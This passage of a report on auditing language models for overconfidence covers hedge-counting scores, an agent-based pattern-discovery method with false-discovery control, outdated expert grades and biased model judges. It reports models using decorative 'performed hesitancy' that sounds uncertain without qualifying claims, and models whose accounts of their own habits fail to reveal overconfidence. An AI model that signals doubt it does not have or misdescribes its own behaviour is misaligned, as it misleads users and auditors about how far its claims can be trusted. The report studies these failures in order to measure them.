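A 200-word answer with one booster and four hedges scores −1.5. If the model's answer after training has four boosters and one hedge, it scores +1.5.

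The measure misses overstatement that uses no boosters. "Bacon causes cancer" has no boosters or hedges, so it scores zero, the same as an answer with three of each. An auditor should therefore also record the share of sentences about the claim that have no hedge.

Counting hedges also fails when the hedges don't qualify the claim. In the sentence "This is a complex area and more research may be needed, but the preservative causes cancer," the word "may" lowers the score without weakening the claim about cancer. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain. Among 225 argumentative texts, those by language models had about twice as much performed hesitancy as those by people. The difference may be partly due to the prompt, because the models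 were told to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers were not.

People also hedge to be polite or to protect their credibility, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, so a model could learn from human writing to say "perhaps" even when its confidence in a claim is very high.

Even sincere hedges are only a rough guide to a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how sure 13 models were when they used each hedge by checking how often their other answers to the same question contradicted the hedged sentence. Most models ranked the hedges in a fairly consistent order from task to task, partly because "no hedge" was included in the ranking. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like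 these, the presence of a hedge matters much more than the choice between "possibly" and "probably".

A better method is to ask raters how likely the claim would seem to someone who had read only the model's answer, without telling them which copy of the model wrote it. Plain overstatement should then affect the ratings much more than decorative hedges do. If an auditor needs to convert phrases into numbers, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) treats each phrase as a range of probabilities with different weights instead of a single probability, which suits vague words like "possible".

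### Searching for overconfidence nobody thought to test

A fixed list of claims misses any subject the auditor didn't think of. An AI agent can look for these subjects by proposing patterns, such as "the model answers questions about fasting without hedging", and testing each with new questions. But if the agent tries enough patterns, some will appear to hold by chance.

Google DeepMind's DISCO, released in November 2026, is designed to limit such mistakes. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on five tasks in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. In one, an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for subjects on which GPT-4o mini states contested claims without any hedge. Its instructions gave "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" as an example of a suitable question. The agent could ask 600 questions, in batches of 20. A pattern counted as real if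 more than 33% of the answers had no hedges, because the researchers expected a well-calibrated model to hedge on at least 67% of contested questions.

Each batch produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the pattern isn't real. DISCO converts it into an evidence value (an "e-value"):

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

The researchers fix $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the formula becomes $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a batch with $p = 0.01$ gives 5. They multiply the values from separate batches, so two such batches give 25.

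The evidence value is like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet. If the pattern isn't real, the expected payout is at most a dollar, so the chance of it reaching $10 is at most one in ten. With a 10% limit on false discoveries and only one pattern to test, the evidence value must therefore reach 10. That takes two batches with $p = 0.01$ each.

Testing more patterns raises the bar. If the agent tests $K$ patterns and the limit is $\alpha$, it can report the top $k$ of them only if each has an evidence value of at least

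$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}.$$

Suppose the agent tests ten patterns and four of them reach 25. The threshold for reporting four is $10/(0.1 \times 4) = 25$, so all four pass. If only three had reached 25 and the rest had stayed near 1, the agent would have reported nothing, because the threshold for reporting three is about 33.

Earlier versions of this rule require the auditor to fix $K$ before starting. With 600 questions in batches of 20, the safe choice is 30. If the agent then tests only 15 patterns, the evidence threshold is twice as high as it needed to be. DISCO uses the number of patterns actually tested, with a small correction to the limit. Its standard version hides the model's answers from the agent and shows only a rough category for the evidence on each pattern, so that lucky results don't influence how many patterns the agent tries. It also stops testing a pattern after three batches,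 or once the evidence value reaches 50. In the hedging task, the guarantee had roughly a 5% chance of not holding.

The researchers then tried to reproduce every reported pattern with 100 new questions. The table shows averages per run for the hedging task.

| Method | Patterns reported | Reproduced | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 | 0.01 |
| Reporting any pattern whose evidence value passes a fixed bar | 12.4 | 12.0 | 0.02 |
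| Agent that keeps a research log | 7.5 | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Agent that adapts tricky questions to earlier answers | 7.5 | 5.2 | 0.15 |
| Fixed list of subjects, one answer per question | 1.9 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Fixed list of subjects, several answers per question | 7.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Asking the model about its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The false discovery rates are estimated from the new tests' p-values, so they don't exactly match the share of patterns that failed. The last five methods had average rates of about 0.4 to 0.95 across all five tasks. A developer can't find out where a model is overconfident by asking it.

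In the table, the fixed bar did as well as DISCO on this task, even though it offers no guarantee about the overall share of false discoveries. DISCO's figure is an average of two versions. The standard version found 17 patterns per run, while a version that let the agent see the model's answers found only about 7.

These results show that GPT-4o mini leaves out hedges on certain subjects, but they don't establish that it is overconfident. A single "may" makes an answer count as hedged, even if the word expresses no real uncertainty. The agent itself classifies questions as contested, so a pattern could consist largely of questions with well-supported answers. The researchers chose the 33% threshold by judgment. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may not hold for questions worded differently.

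An auditor could adapt the method by asking the copies from before and after training every question, then looking for subjects on which the newer copy drops hedges the older one used. That comparison wouldn't need the 33% threshold, but the auditor would still need experts to grade the claims in each pattern before calling the newer copy overconfident.

### Grades that are disputed or out of date

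For questions that no panel has graded, such as how much plastic is in the brain, an auditor would have to recruit graders, and the choice of graders could decide the result. Chemists who worked on the brain measurements and chemists who objected to them would probably grade the same claim differently.

One solution is to have two panels grade each component separately and count a model as overconfident only if its score is above both grades. This would make the audit fairer but less sensitive, especially on the most disputed claims. It would also measure how much experts agree, which Lacombe and colleagues note has not yet been done for the climate claims. Without that measurement, nobody knows what score a well-informed model should get.

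Grades also change as evidence comes in. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the conclusions of research reviews had changed. Eight models scored higher against the older conclusions than against the latest ones. A model may therefore look overconfident because it learned a grade that was correct at the time.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) seems to report the opposite. When asked what guidelines had recommended in a particular past year, models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. Both findings can be true, because a model may repeat an outdated conclusion as if it were current and still be unable to say which year it belongs to. An auditor therefore can't reliably tell whether a model is out of date by asking it for "the 2015 view".

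An outdated grade distorts a before-and-after comparison less than it distorts a single test. Suppose the experts have since raised the first claim in the invented example from 0 to 2. Against the new grades, the model was underconfident by 0.375 before training and overconfident by 0.4 after it. The rise is still 0.775, because the grades cancel out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. But training looked like a plain loss of calibration under the old grades, whereas under the new ones the model went from too cautious to too sure by about the same amount.

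Auditors should record the date of every grade and keep the old grade when it changes. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) provides an example to follow. It pairs 1,709 changes in medical guidelines with the evidence behind them and compares a model's answers when it is given no documents, only the old guideline, or the full evidence. If a model gives the outdated answer from memory but the current one when it has the evidence, its problem is old information, not a failure to weigh what it reads.

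### Judges that share the bias

An audit with thousands of free-text answers will probably need a language model to judge them, and that judge may have been trained on the same campaign pages as the model under test. Suppose the tested model overstates 50 alarming claims and 50 reassuring ones, and the judge detects 30 of the alarming overstatements and 45 of the reassuring ones. The audit would then wrongly show that the model leans towards reassurance. Comparing copies of the model from before and after training wouldn't fully solve this, because if training added 20 alarming overstatements, the same judge would detect only about 12 of them.

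Judge models, like reward models, can penalise caution. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 70B preferred the answers of a stronger GPT model to those of a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. The figure fell to 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers without changing their content. These are old models, but the result is a good reason to ask a judge how certain an answer makes one claim sound, rather than which copy gives "better" answers.

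Yun and colleagues chose a judge from a different family of models than the ones they tested. This should reduce any bias toward a familiar style, but it protects less against shared assumptions, because different companies train their models on much of the same web text. Giving the judge the experts' grade and a summary of the evidence, much as ConflictScore gives its judge the sources, would make it rely less on what it learned in training.

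The most direct safeguard is to test the judge first. The auditor can have people write answers that overstate alarming and reassuring claims by known amounts, then measure how many of each the judge catches. Human raters need checking too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort models' free-form advice into five kinds of verdict, the two raters agreed on 66.1% of the answers. With only two categories, they agreed on 88.7%. Asking whether an answer overstates the evidence will probably give more reliable results than asking for a score out of ten.
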